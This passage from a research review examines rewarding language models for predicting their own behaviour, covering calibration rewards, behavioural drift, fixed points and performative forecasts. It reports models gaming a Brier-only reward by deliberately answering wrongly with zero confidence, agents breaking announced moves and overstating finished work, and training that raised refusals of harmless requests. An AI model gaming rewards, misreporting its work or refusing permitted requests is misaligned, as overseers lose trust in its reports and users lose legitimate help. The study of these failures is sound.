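A model that could see its own secret prediction would avoid the trade-off. It could pick a throw at random, predict it and then make it, earning the whole bonus while still breaking even in the game. If the opponent could also see the prediction, the model would lose every time it made the throw it had predicted.

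The same conflict arises wherever someone gains by anticipating the model, for instance when it chooses which expense claims to audit. It also arises when users want variety, such as when they ask a model to suggest names for a café. If the trainer doesn't reward variety, nothing offsets the prediction bonus, however small.

The problem comes from rewarding accurate self-prediction, since an agent can predict itself without such a reward. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues study a theoretical agent based on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and plans exhaustively. Their version, Self-AIXI, replaces this planning with predictions of its own later actions, based on its past behaviour. It then chooses the best next action given those predictions. Catt and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that its expected performance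 approaches AIXI's. Self-AIXI uses its predictions to do better at the task, but its reward comes only from the environment, so it would gain nothing by making itself easier to predict.

### Getting an answer wrong on purpose

Trainers also reward models for predicting whether their own answers are correct. A model answers a factual question and states its confidence, and the reward depends on how well that confidence fits the result. The model can't change the facts, but it chooses the answer, so it can influence whether that answer is correct.

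Suppose a model's best answer has an 80 percent chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and honestly states a confidence of 0.8, its average Brier penalty is 0.16. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, the penalty is 0. A reward based only on the Brier score therefore favours deliberate mistakes on every question where the model's confidence in its best answer is below 1.

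In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training can produce this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on several sets of questions. On the easy problems in a mathematics set called BigMath, its accuracy was 95.4 percent when they rewarded only correct answers and 0.03 percent when they rewarded only the Brier score. With the Brier reward, accuracy was close to zero on the other sets too. Models that exploited a reward in this way gave replies such as "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

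Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed a remedy, which they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They add 1 for a correct answer and then subtract the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that honestly, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, one with a 50 percent chance earns 0.25, and a deliberate mistake earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

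The model's incentive to give up depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. If the trainer doubles the Brier penalty, the average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Giving up earns 0, so the model should give up on any question it is more likely than not to get wrong. A logarithmic penalty causes the same problem even without doubling, because it grows without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty. The model then does better by giving up when its confidence is below about 65 percent.

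Tan and colleagues also tested the doubled penalty, comparing it with rewarding correctness alone. On questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed, accuracy fell from 62.7 to 53.0 percent on the easy questions, from 42.5 to 23.2 percent on the medium ones and from 21.0 to 9.6 percent on the hard ones. On BigMath, accuracy barely changed, although the model got most of the hard problems wrong and should have earned more reward by giving up on them. On a third set of questions, the model gave almost no correct answers. With RLCR's undoubled penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. The arithmetic shows which behaviour a reward favours, but not whether a particular training run will produce it.

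Damani and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that low confidence would sometimes be justified. They also trained it separately on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with rewarding correctness alone. They calculated the calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and measuring the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers.

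| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after mathematics training | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The model became much better at judging its own answers and lost almost no accuracy. Part of the improvement came from instructing the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues left out that reasoning during testing, the error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. That is still far below 0.37, so most of the gain seems to come from the reward. The error on unfamiliar questions was still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

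RLCR also pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time, since p² is largest for the most likely answer. The trainer wants this for a factual question. The remedy works because correctness gives the trainer a separate reason to reward one answer over another. A choice between Lisbon and Prague has no correct answer, so the trainer would need some other measure of a good recommendation to weigh against the bonus for predictability.

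### Have models become more predictable?

The most direct evidence comes from small neural networks. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort photographs into ten categories and judge whether film reviews were positive. Some also had to predict the activity of their own inner layers. Training could reduce the prediction error either by improving the predictions or by making the activity easier to predict, because the same adjustments affected both.

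The self-predicting networks were simpler on two measures. The connection strengths in their final layer were less spread out, and by one estimate the networks effectively used fewer parameters. In most cases the effect grew as the researchers gave self-prediction more weight. Accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews. When self-prediction had a very large weight, the smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn their main task.

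Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network learns to model itself partly by making itself easier to model. Their results support this for a network's internal activity. They didn't test whether the networks' answers also became easier for an outsider to predict, and their tasks had correct answers, so a network had little room to choose more predictable ones.

The closest experiment with language models is another one by Pres and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to state a rule for handling a type of request, such as those involving personal data, and separately gave it actual requests of that type. A jury of eight copies of the model, each with different ethical instructions, judged whether each response followed the rule. In one version, which they call behaviour training, the reward was used to train the model to fit its responses to the rules.

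Pres and colleagues anticipated that a model could earn this reward by saying it would refuse every request and then doing so, so they added a reward for engaging with requests and mixed in ordinary training on following instructions. They found that models drifted towards stating the same vague principle, such as "be safe", for every type of request. A prediction that vague is hard to get wrong, so a model can score well without changing its behaviour.

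To test whether Llama's behaviour had become more predictable, Pres and colleagues asked a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to guess whether Llama would refuse borderline requests, without showing Gemini the rules. Gemini was right 73.0 percent of the time before behaviour training and 78.5 percent afterwards. But it was right 81.5 percent of the time when the training instead rewarded responses that Llama itself endorsed, with no stated rule, so the increase can't be credited to the reward for consistency. The researchers think Llama's original rules were so vague that fitting them pushed its behaviour towards a generic, well-behaved default, which an outsider can guess anyway.

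The model in that experiment didn't see its rule when it responded, but the models in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could see what they had said. Groups of five models played games over ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, read all the announcements and then chose its move. Nobody rewarded the models for doing what they had announced.

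The share of broken announcements ranged from 0 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game that rewards joint effort, to 98.6 percent, for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. In the games with the most broken announcements, models had already planned more than 90 percent of the breaks privately, so their private plans predicted their actions well even though their public announcements didn't. Seeing its own announcement evidently isn't enough to make a model follow it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also had models act after reading announcements in their name, but the experimenters chose them, so they weren't self-predictions.

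There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model predicts its action, sees the prediction when it acts and receives a reward for matching it. Such an experiment would need a careful comparison, because models also become more predictable for other reasons. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. In models that had been through the later stages of training, entropy was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued someone else's. Given an open-ended prompt, these models had also largely settled on a topic before producing the first word, unlike models that had been through only the first stage of training.

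None of this required a reward for self-prediction. Asvin G. and Lindsey also cite earlier work in which common reinforcement learning algorithms reduced entropy even when the rewards were random. A convincing experiment would therefore train two copies of the model, one with the reward for matching and one with the same rewards shuffled between conversations. If the first copy's recommendations became more uniform than the second's, the reward for matching would be the likely cause.

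### When predictability is useful

Sometimes more predictable behaviour is the aim. If a model with access to someone's computer says that it won't delete any files, the user wants that to be true, and doesn't much care whether it was a forecast or a commitment. *Empty Commitments* (2026) lists recent findings that AI agents agree to instructions about how to work and then break them, claim to have finished more than they have, and write reports that contradict their own logs. The paper itself is about promises that an agent can't keep because it lacks the means, such as a promise to send a reminder tomorrow from an agent that stops running today. A reward for matching words and deeds would discourage both kinds of broken promise, by making agents more likely to follow instructions they have agreed to and less likely to offer reminders they can't send.

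Other agents can benefit too. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting gaps in their winnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Yet broken announcements didn't always hurt the group. In a game where diners split the bill, five copies of Llama regularly announced they would order the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one. All five did better than they would have if each had ordered purely in its own interest.

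Behaviour training also made Llama safer in the experiment by Pres and colleagues. Its failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, fell from 15 to 0.5 percent. But it refused 10 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. Pres and colleagues warn that this kind of training may also discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

Consistency doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model can become consistent by lowering its standards. When Pres and colleagues trained only the stated rules, Llama still complied with a request for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Its rule for such requests changed to exclude only unrelated things, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems, and the jury gave the rule and response a perfect score.

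A trainer who wants a model's actions to match its earlier statement can show the model that statement, so that it can earn the reward without doing the same thing every time. But the reward will still favour promises that are easy to keep. If a coding agent writes "I will make some changes to the program", that is more likely to be right than "I will fix the bug without changing any other function", even though the second statement is far more useful. The trainer would also have to reward the agent for fixing the bug and for making statements specific enough to check.

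## Does training on self-prediction change the behaviour being predicted?

Training a model to predict its own behaviour usually changes that behaviour. The same parameters produce the predictions and the actions, so adjusting them to improve the predictions can also alter the actions. This side effect is called behavioural drift, and it can leave a model accurately predicting how it acted before training instead of how it acts now. In published experiments the drift has ranged from slight to large, and some models' predictions have matched their changed behaviour.

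Scoring predictions against a record of the system's behaviour made before training removes the reward for being predictable, but the behaviour can still drift during training.

### A loop with dates

A trainer asks a model for a weekend recommendation in 100 fresh conversations, and it recommends Lisbon in 60 of them. The trainer then writes a training example with the question "In how many of 100 conversations would you recommend Lisbon?" and the label "60", and fine-tunes the model until it gives that answer. When the trainer repeats the first test, the model recommends Lisbon 66 times, so the label, which was accurate before fine-tuning, is now wrong.

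The trainer's log can contain both the label and the 66 recommendations without contradiction, because the label describes one model and the recommendations come from another. The case resembles the crocodile's in that learning the prediction has made it false, but the crocodile has to fit a single act to a prediction of that same act.

The trainer can now use 66 as the label and train again. Repeating this produces a sequence of models, each with its own definite behaviour. The sequence reaches a fixed point when training on the latest label no longer changes the behaviour. The number might go from 60 to 66, then to 67.2 and 67.4, and settle near 67.5. It might also never settle. If learning to say "mostly Lisbon" made the model favour Prague, and learning to say "mostly Prague" made it favour Lisbon, the labels would alternate for as long as the trainer kept going, though each would be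 correct when the trainer recorded it.

Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models' descriptions of their own habits are mostly generic, write one round of this loop as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M)).

In each round of training, the trainer records how a model M behaves and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model, M₀, using that record as the labels. G(M) is the resulting model. The first round produces M₁ = G(M₀), and the second produces M₂ = G(M₁). Every round starts from M₀, so one round affects the next only through the labels. M is a fixed point if G(M) behaves just as M does.

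### One round with four models

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of G on four models. They wanted a trait on which models differ, so that a model couldn't predict itself just by knowing how AI systems usually behave. They found one in a large set of yes-or-no questions from Anthropic, covering 151 categories of behaviour. The answer that affirms the behaviour is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others.

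A model's acquiescence gap measures roughly how far it leans towards "yes" whatever the question. If a model expresses a liking for risk in 80 percent of the questions where "yes" would express it, but in only 50 percent of those where "no" would, its gap is 30 percentage points. How often a model agrees overall varies little between models, but Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between different models' gaps.

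In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The label was the rate the researchers had measured, such as 83. After training, they measured the model's behaviour again and compared its predictions with both the old and new behaviour. The table shows results for 40 categories left out of training. The first three columns of figures are correlations. Drift is the size of the change in the gap, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

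| Model | Before training: predictions and behaviour | After training: predictions and new behaviour | After training: predictions and old behaviour | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.463 | +0.934 | +0.736 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.762 | +0.851 | +0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.761 | +0.949 | +0.942 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | +0.719 | +0.713 | 0.042 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, so its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well, and it nearly reached a fixed point in one round. DeepSeek's behaviour changed even less, but its predictions were less accurate, so stable behaviour does not guarantee accurate self-prediction.

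Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, which drifted most, partly describes its old behaviour. Their figures are stronger evidence of this for Qwen, whose predictions correlated better with its old behaviour than with its new behaviour. Llama's predictions correlated better with its new behaviour, even though that behaviour was measured on fewer questions, which would tend to lower the correlation. In these four models, greater drift went with a wider gap between the two correlations, but it didn't determine which was higher.

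### Better predictions or more typical behaviour?

A model can also become better at predicting itself because its behaviour has become more ordinary. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar used DiscrimEval, their evaluation of bias in decisions about loans and jobs. After training, the correlation between Gemma's description of itself and its behaviour on this test rose by 0.408. The correlation between Gemma's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models also rose, by 0.119. That average involves no self-description, so this rise means Gemma had become more typical.

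Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimate of how much each model learned about itself: 0.289 for Gemma, 0.135 for DeepSeek, 0.092 for Llama and 0.065 for Qwen. These estimates are rough, because differences between correlations can't be split neatly by cause, but all four are positive.

The researchers also trained Llama the way Binder and colleagues had, to predict single answers, such as the second word of its reply. Llama's description of its own bias on DiscrimEval again improved, but the subtraction removed essentially all of the gain, so the improvement came from Llama's behaviour becoming more typical.

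Blandfort and Pawar did reproduce Binder's finding about single answers. Llama's accuracy at predicting them rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for always giving the most common answer. Gemma's rose from 52.9 to 64.7 percent. But the average correlation between the models' descriptions of their habits and their measured behaviour barely changed, going from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.03 to −0.03 for Gemma. So a model that gets better at predicting its next reply may not get better at describing its habits.

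Another kind of label recorded only how a model differed from a typical one, for example that it would say "yes" 17 fewer times in 100. On DiscrimEval, using these labels raised Gemma's estimate from 0.289 to 0.403 but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.135 to −0.042, so they are not a dependable remedy.

### Predictions that move with the behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of the models' own earlier behaviour. They found that the models often described their current behaviour better than the earlier behaviour, as long as the training also discouraged drift.

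Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and one of their tasks used multiple-choice exam questions with a hint added. Suppose the original model answers A when the prompt contains "Hint: A" and B when it doesn't. The researchers then train it to predict that removing the hint would change its answer to B. During this training, the model starts answering B with or without the hint. The correct prediction is now that removing the hint would change nothing, but none of the training labels for this question contained that prediction.

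The other tasks worked in the same way. In one, the model judged whether people in Reddit posts had behaved badly, with or without an instruction framing the story. In the other, it decided whether to refuse a request, with or without a description of the user, such as a certified sex-education teacher. The training minimised

error on the labels + λ × drift from the original answers.

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the trained model's answers to ordinary questions, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises it. With λ at 1, behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different descriptions, the model's description matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time on the exam questions, 82 percent on the Reddit posts and 63 percent on refusals.

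Models trained without the penalty showed the reverse result, describing their original behaviour better than their current behaviour. Their behaviour had also changed much more. On the exam questions, the model trained with the penalty kept both of its original answers, with and without the hint, in about 86 percent of cases, compared with about 54 percent for the model trained without it.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe by training a fresh copy of the original model on the drifted model's behaviour. The copy described that behaviour correctly 78.5 percent of the time, the same score the drifted model had achieved in describing the original. The drifted model described itself correctly about 88 percent of the time. This is close to the comparison between nearly identical models that Binder's experiment lacked, and here the model did have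 an advantage in describing its own behaviour.

The experiment trained a copy of the original model on labels from the first trained model, so it was also, in effect, a second round of Blandfort and Pawar's loop with a drift penalty added. The copy's behaviour drifted away from its labels too, and its predictions again fitted its own behaviour better than the behaviour in the labels. So the sequence had not reached a fixed point after two rounds.

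Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. They tested this by writing new labels at every training step and deliberately making a fixed share of them wrong. When at least 70 percent of the labels were right, the model described itself better than it described the original model. At 60 percent or below, the accuracy of both descriptions collapsed. The model's behaviour stayed about equally far from the original's in all these runs, so that distance could not explain the change.

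The threshold of 0.7 probably doesn't apply generally. The researchers made each parameter adjustment five times larger than usual for this experiment, because at the usual size even many wrong labels did little harm. In another experiment, they trained Qwen on labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, which matched Qwen's own labels only 53 percent of the time. Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama or its original self, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 percent. Larger adjustments also produced more drift and, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, a bigger advantage for the current behaviour. They leave this as an open problem.

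To see how a model's predictions could follow its behaviour, Guo and colleagues used activation patching, copying the model's internal activity from one run into another. They took two exam questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint would change the model's answer and one where it would not. They copied the activity at one point in the network from the first question to the second and measured how far this shifted the answer. They then did the same while the model was predicting whether its answer would change, and repeated both tests at many other points.

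In the model trained with the penalty, the points that shifted the answer most also tended to shift the prediction most, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. Training with the penalty seems to have made the prediction reuse the computation that produces the answer. If so, a drift in the answer would shift the prediction too. This explanation is incomplete, because for the answer the model gives without the hint, the researchers found a correlation only when they copied in one of the two directions.

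The link also extended to behaviour that the model had just learned. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", but did not teach it to predict how hints would affect those answers. Qwen predicted those effects correctly 90.5 percent of the time.

### Nine kinds of question and one fixed record

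Both of these studies used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so their experiment is closer to rewarding a model for correct self-predictions. They also asked a wider range of questions.

A model can be asked to predict whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight. The correct answer is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note saying that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately, both models predicted that the note would make no difference.

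The benchmark has nine tasks, and skill on each is the margin over a dummy predictor that ignores the particular question. The dummy always gives the more common answer to yes-or-no questions and the average for questions that ask for a probability. Its score is set at zero on the two tasks that ask for free text. The table shows the skill of Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on a mixture of tasks.

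| What the model has to do | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer | −0.107 | −0.003 |
| Predict its full output | +0.174 | +0.236 |
| Estimate how likely an edit is to change its answer | −0.110 | −0.015 |
| Estimate how likely it is to answer correctly | −0.048 | +0.026 |
| Recall how confident it was in an answer | −0.261 | −0.097 |
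| Pick which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | −0.058 | +0.112 |
| Pick which part of the prompt affects its answer most | −0.026 | −0.018 |
| Write an edit that would change its answer | +0.492 | +0.591 |
| Estimate how likely its output is to have some feature | −0.116 | −0.006 |
| **Average** | **−0.007** | **+0.092** |

Before any training, the best of 18 models was DeepSeek-V3.1, with an average skill of +0.147. The highest possible score is 1.

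To create the training data, the researchers had another language model propose edits to prompts from about 100 public datasets, then ran the original and edited prompts to see which edits changed the model's answer. They recorded the results once, before training began, and used them as labels. A reply earned up to 1 point for agreeing with the label and another 0.5 for following the required format. For the final test, however, they took new measurements of the trained model's behaviour, on four sets of questions kept out of the training, so a model that had only learned to predict its earlier behaviour would have lost points wherever that behaviour had changed.

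Average skill rose for all three models that Zeng and colleagues trained on the mixture. Besides Llama's gain, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from +0.080 to +0.127 and Qwen3-8B from +0.108 to +0.120. These averages overstate the models' skill because the free-text tasks have no real dummy predictor to beat. On the other seven tasks, the trained Llama averages almost exactly zero, so training only brought it level with a rule that ignores the question. Some of the improvement also came from tidier formatting, since a reply that the scoring program can't read counts as a failure. The researchers estimate that better self-prediction accounts for 88 percent of the rise in Qwen's raw score, but only 45 percent of Llama's and 38 percent of GPT-OSS's.

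They then tested whether models predict themselves better than other models can. Qwen and GPT-OSS did when estimating how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen's skill in predicting itself was 0.129, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen, and GPT-OSS also predicted itself better than Qwen did. But Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on records of both models, and found that the other model always did as well as the model predicting itself. The advantage over a near-twin in the hint experiment therefore doesn't seem to extend to self-prediction in general.

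### Does it help to refresh the labels?

Zeng and colleagues argued that they could keep their labels fixed because training changed the models only slightly. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. To test the assumption, they periodically replaced some labels with new ones from the partly trained model, and they report no significant difference in performance.

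That report refers to supervised fine-tuning to estimate how likely an edit is to change an answer. The score was how often Llama gave a higher probability to an edit that changed its answer than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. With the best kind of training example, the score was 0.731 without refreshing and between 0.718 and 0.725 with it. With examples containing only the probability, refreshing raised the score in some runs and lowered it in others.

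Under reinforcement learning, refreshing the labels lowered the score from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665, and the score fell furthest when the researchers refreshed more labels at a time. Small drift can't explain the drop, because the new labels would then have been nearly the same as the old ones. The refreshing itself may have added noise. On the whole benchmark, a run with refreshed labels reached an average skill of +0.039, about the same as the +0.037 of a run without them, but a longer run without refreshing reached +0.070. Zeng and colleagues recommend against refreshing, which also slows training.

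The researchers could not use fixed labels when the model had to write its own edit, because nobody can know in advance what it will write. They had to run each edited prompt during training to see whether the answer changed. If such a check uses the current model, the model can also earn the reward by becoming easier to sway. There is little sign that this happened. Training Llama on this task alone raised its skill at the task from +0.492 to +0.551, but training it only to recall its confidence raised the same skill to +0.587.

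### When are old labels good enough?

All three studies found that training a model on a record of its past behaviour can make it better at predicting its behaviour after training. They differ on how much protection is needed against training changing that behaviour. Guo and colleagues penalised drift and found that even a weak penalty was enough, with λ as low as 0.005. Karvonen and colleagues also used a penalty to preserve the model's behaviour. Zeng and colleagues relied on small updates instead, which carries some risk, because Blandfort and Pawar also trained only LoRA parameters and Llama's gap still moved by 27 percentage points.

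The number of parameters that LoRA adds may also affect whether a model predicts its current behaviour or its old behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that predictions matched the current behaviour better only when they added a fairly large number. With fewer, predictions matched both about equally or the old behaviour slightly better, even though the behaviour had drifted. This might explain why Qwen2.5-72B kept describing its old behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, but the comparison is loose because they trained it on habits rather than single answers.

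The training method also matters. When Zeng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama one of the nine tasks, its average skill fell from −0.007 to −0.069, because it began to produce gibberish on some of the others. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the average to +0.070.

The training score compares a model's predictions with labels recorded before training, so a trainer can't use it to tell whether the model is describing its current behaviour or its earlier behaviour. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.949 with the old labels but only 0.851 with its new behaviour. The researchers found the lower figure only by measuring the model's behaviour again.

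## Do randomisation and separate scoring remove the circularity?

The answer depends on what the trainer randomises and hides. A crocodile that tosses a coin still breaks its promise if the parent predicts that it will keep the child. Asking for a probability often ensures that an accurate forecast exists, but the reward may still favour an inaccurate one. Hiding a prediction from anyone who could react to it removes the predictor's incentive to use it to influence them. Choosing actions at random or making predictors compete can also remove that incentive, but the proofs assume that the predictor doesn't choose the action.

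### A coin for the crocodile

Tossing a coin after hearing "you will not return him" wouldn't help the crocodile, because returning the child and keeping him both break the promise. Sealing the parent's answer in an envelope until the crocodile has acted wouldn't help either. If the answer is "you will not return him", the crocodile has broken its word whatever it did.

The crocodile could use a coin to keep a different promise, that the probability of returning the child will equal the probability that the prediction is right. If it returns him with probability p, the prediction "You will not return him" is right with probability 1 − p. These probabilities are equal when p is one half, so the crocodile can keep this promise by tossing a fair coin, but the parent gets the child back only when the prediction is wrong.

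Scoring a model after it acts creates no contradiction for randomisation to remove. Tossing a coin to decide whether to reward a correct prediction would halve the average reward for every way of behaving, so the behaviour that earned the most before would still earn the most. If the model is also rewarded for something else, such as winning a game, the coin toss has the same effect as halving the prediction bonus.

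### Can a forecast allow for its own effect?

Suppose a model states a probability q that it will recommend Lisbon, and can read this forecast when it makes the recommendation. Let f(q) be the actual probability that it recommends Lisbon after stating q. The forecast is accurate if f(q) = q. Such a q is a fixed point of f, a forecast that is still correct after its own effect on the recommendation.

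At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. At q = 0, the difference f(q) − q is at least 0, because f(0) is a probability and can't be negative. At q = 1, the difference is at most 0, because f(1) can't be above 1. By the intermediate value theorem, the difference must equal 0 for some q between 0 and 1 inclusive, and at that point f(q) = q.

A model that tends to act against its own forecasts might have f(q) = 1 − q, so if it gives Lisbon a probability of 0.9, it recommends Lisbon only 10 percent of the time. It still has one accurate forecast, 0.5, which is the fixed point of f. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites two papers from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Simon, that treat forecasts as fixed points.

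The proof fails if f jumps. Suppose the model is certain to recommend Lisbon if it has given Lisbon a probability below one half, and certain not to otherwise. Then no forecast is accurate. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar example in public health. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and the distancing prevents those cases.

The model can create a fixed point by randomising at the threshold. If it states a probability of exactly one half and then picks a city with a fair coin, its forecast is accurate. A coin toss works here, though it failed for the crocodile, because the model is forecasting a probability and the toss can make the recommendation exactly that likely.

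*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) extends this trick to all programs of a certain kind. It describes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above that number and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

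Random answers let the oracle handle a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and random answers are allowed in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet these conditions for every such question at once. They also show that when programs use it to play games against each other, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In a game where one player wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ, each program shows heads half the time.

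A real predictor can't look up these answers. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could approach the right answers through successive guesses, though it might never know how close it was. The paper also describes the assumption that all the players consult the same oracle as hard to justify, and leaves the connection with self-prediction for future work.

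The crocodile's own promise can still be impossible to keep when the parent states a probability. Suppose the crocodile promises to return the child if and only if the parent states the exact probability that it will, and the parent says "zero". If the probability is above zero, the parent is wrong and the crocodile must keep the child. But if the probability is zero, the parent is right and the crocodile must return him.

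### An accurate forecast may not pay best

Even when an accurate forecast exists, a model may get a higher reward for an inaccurate one. Suppose that when the model gives Lisbon a probability of q, it recommends Lisbon with probability f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q. The only accurate forecast is one third, since 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3, and its average Brier penalty is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222. If the model instead gives Lisbon a probability of 0, it still recommends Lisbon 20 percent of the time, so the forecast is wrong, but the average penalty is only 0.2.

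Moving the forecast from one third to 0 raises the squared-error term of the penalty, (q − p)², from 0 to 0.04, but it lowers the uncertainty term, p(1 − p), from 0.222 to 0.16. Since the real probability p is f(q) here, the total penalty is 0.2 + 0.2q², so a forecast of 0 gives the lowest penalty.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, so no forecast can be accurate. The forecast with the lowest penalty is exactly 70 percent, which is just too low for the patient to get the extra care.

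| Real probability after forecast q | Accurate forecast | Average penalty | Best-scoring forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.4q | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 − q | 1/2 | 0.250 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| q (the model copies its forecast) | Every forecast | q(1 − q) | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 if q is above 0.7, otherwise 0.9 (the hospital) | None | – | 0.7 | 0.130 |

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. They show that for every strictly proper rule (a proper rule that allows no ties for the best forecast) and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which that forecast is the only accurate one but another scores better.

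They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if f is a smooth function drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at the edge of the range. With the Brier score, this happens because a small change in q from an accurate forecast adds only a tiny squared error, but changes the uncertainty by an amount roughly proportional to the shift in p. Moving q in one direction therefore lowers the total penalty. The exception is when p is exactly one half, where uncertainty is at its peak and a small shift barely changes it, so the model with f(q) = 1 − q gains nothing by misreporting.

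Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. On average, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to was 0.10. If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, they show how to design scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. But any such rule must penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, and a few cents when it is near one half. With three outcomes, as in rock-paper-scissors, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

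Having several possible accurate forecasts can be as troublesome as having none. In another of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each turn out to be accurate. The Brier penalty is 0.24 for the 60 percent forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two, so 10 and 90 percent score equally well, although one means that a bank run is unlikely and the other that it is likely. In a discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum version of the paper, one of the authors agrees that "self-fulfilling prophecy" should perhaps mean only cases with at least two possible fixed points.

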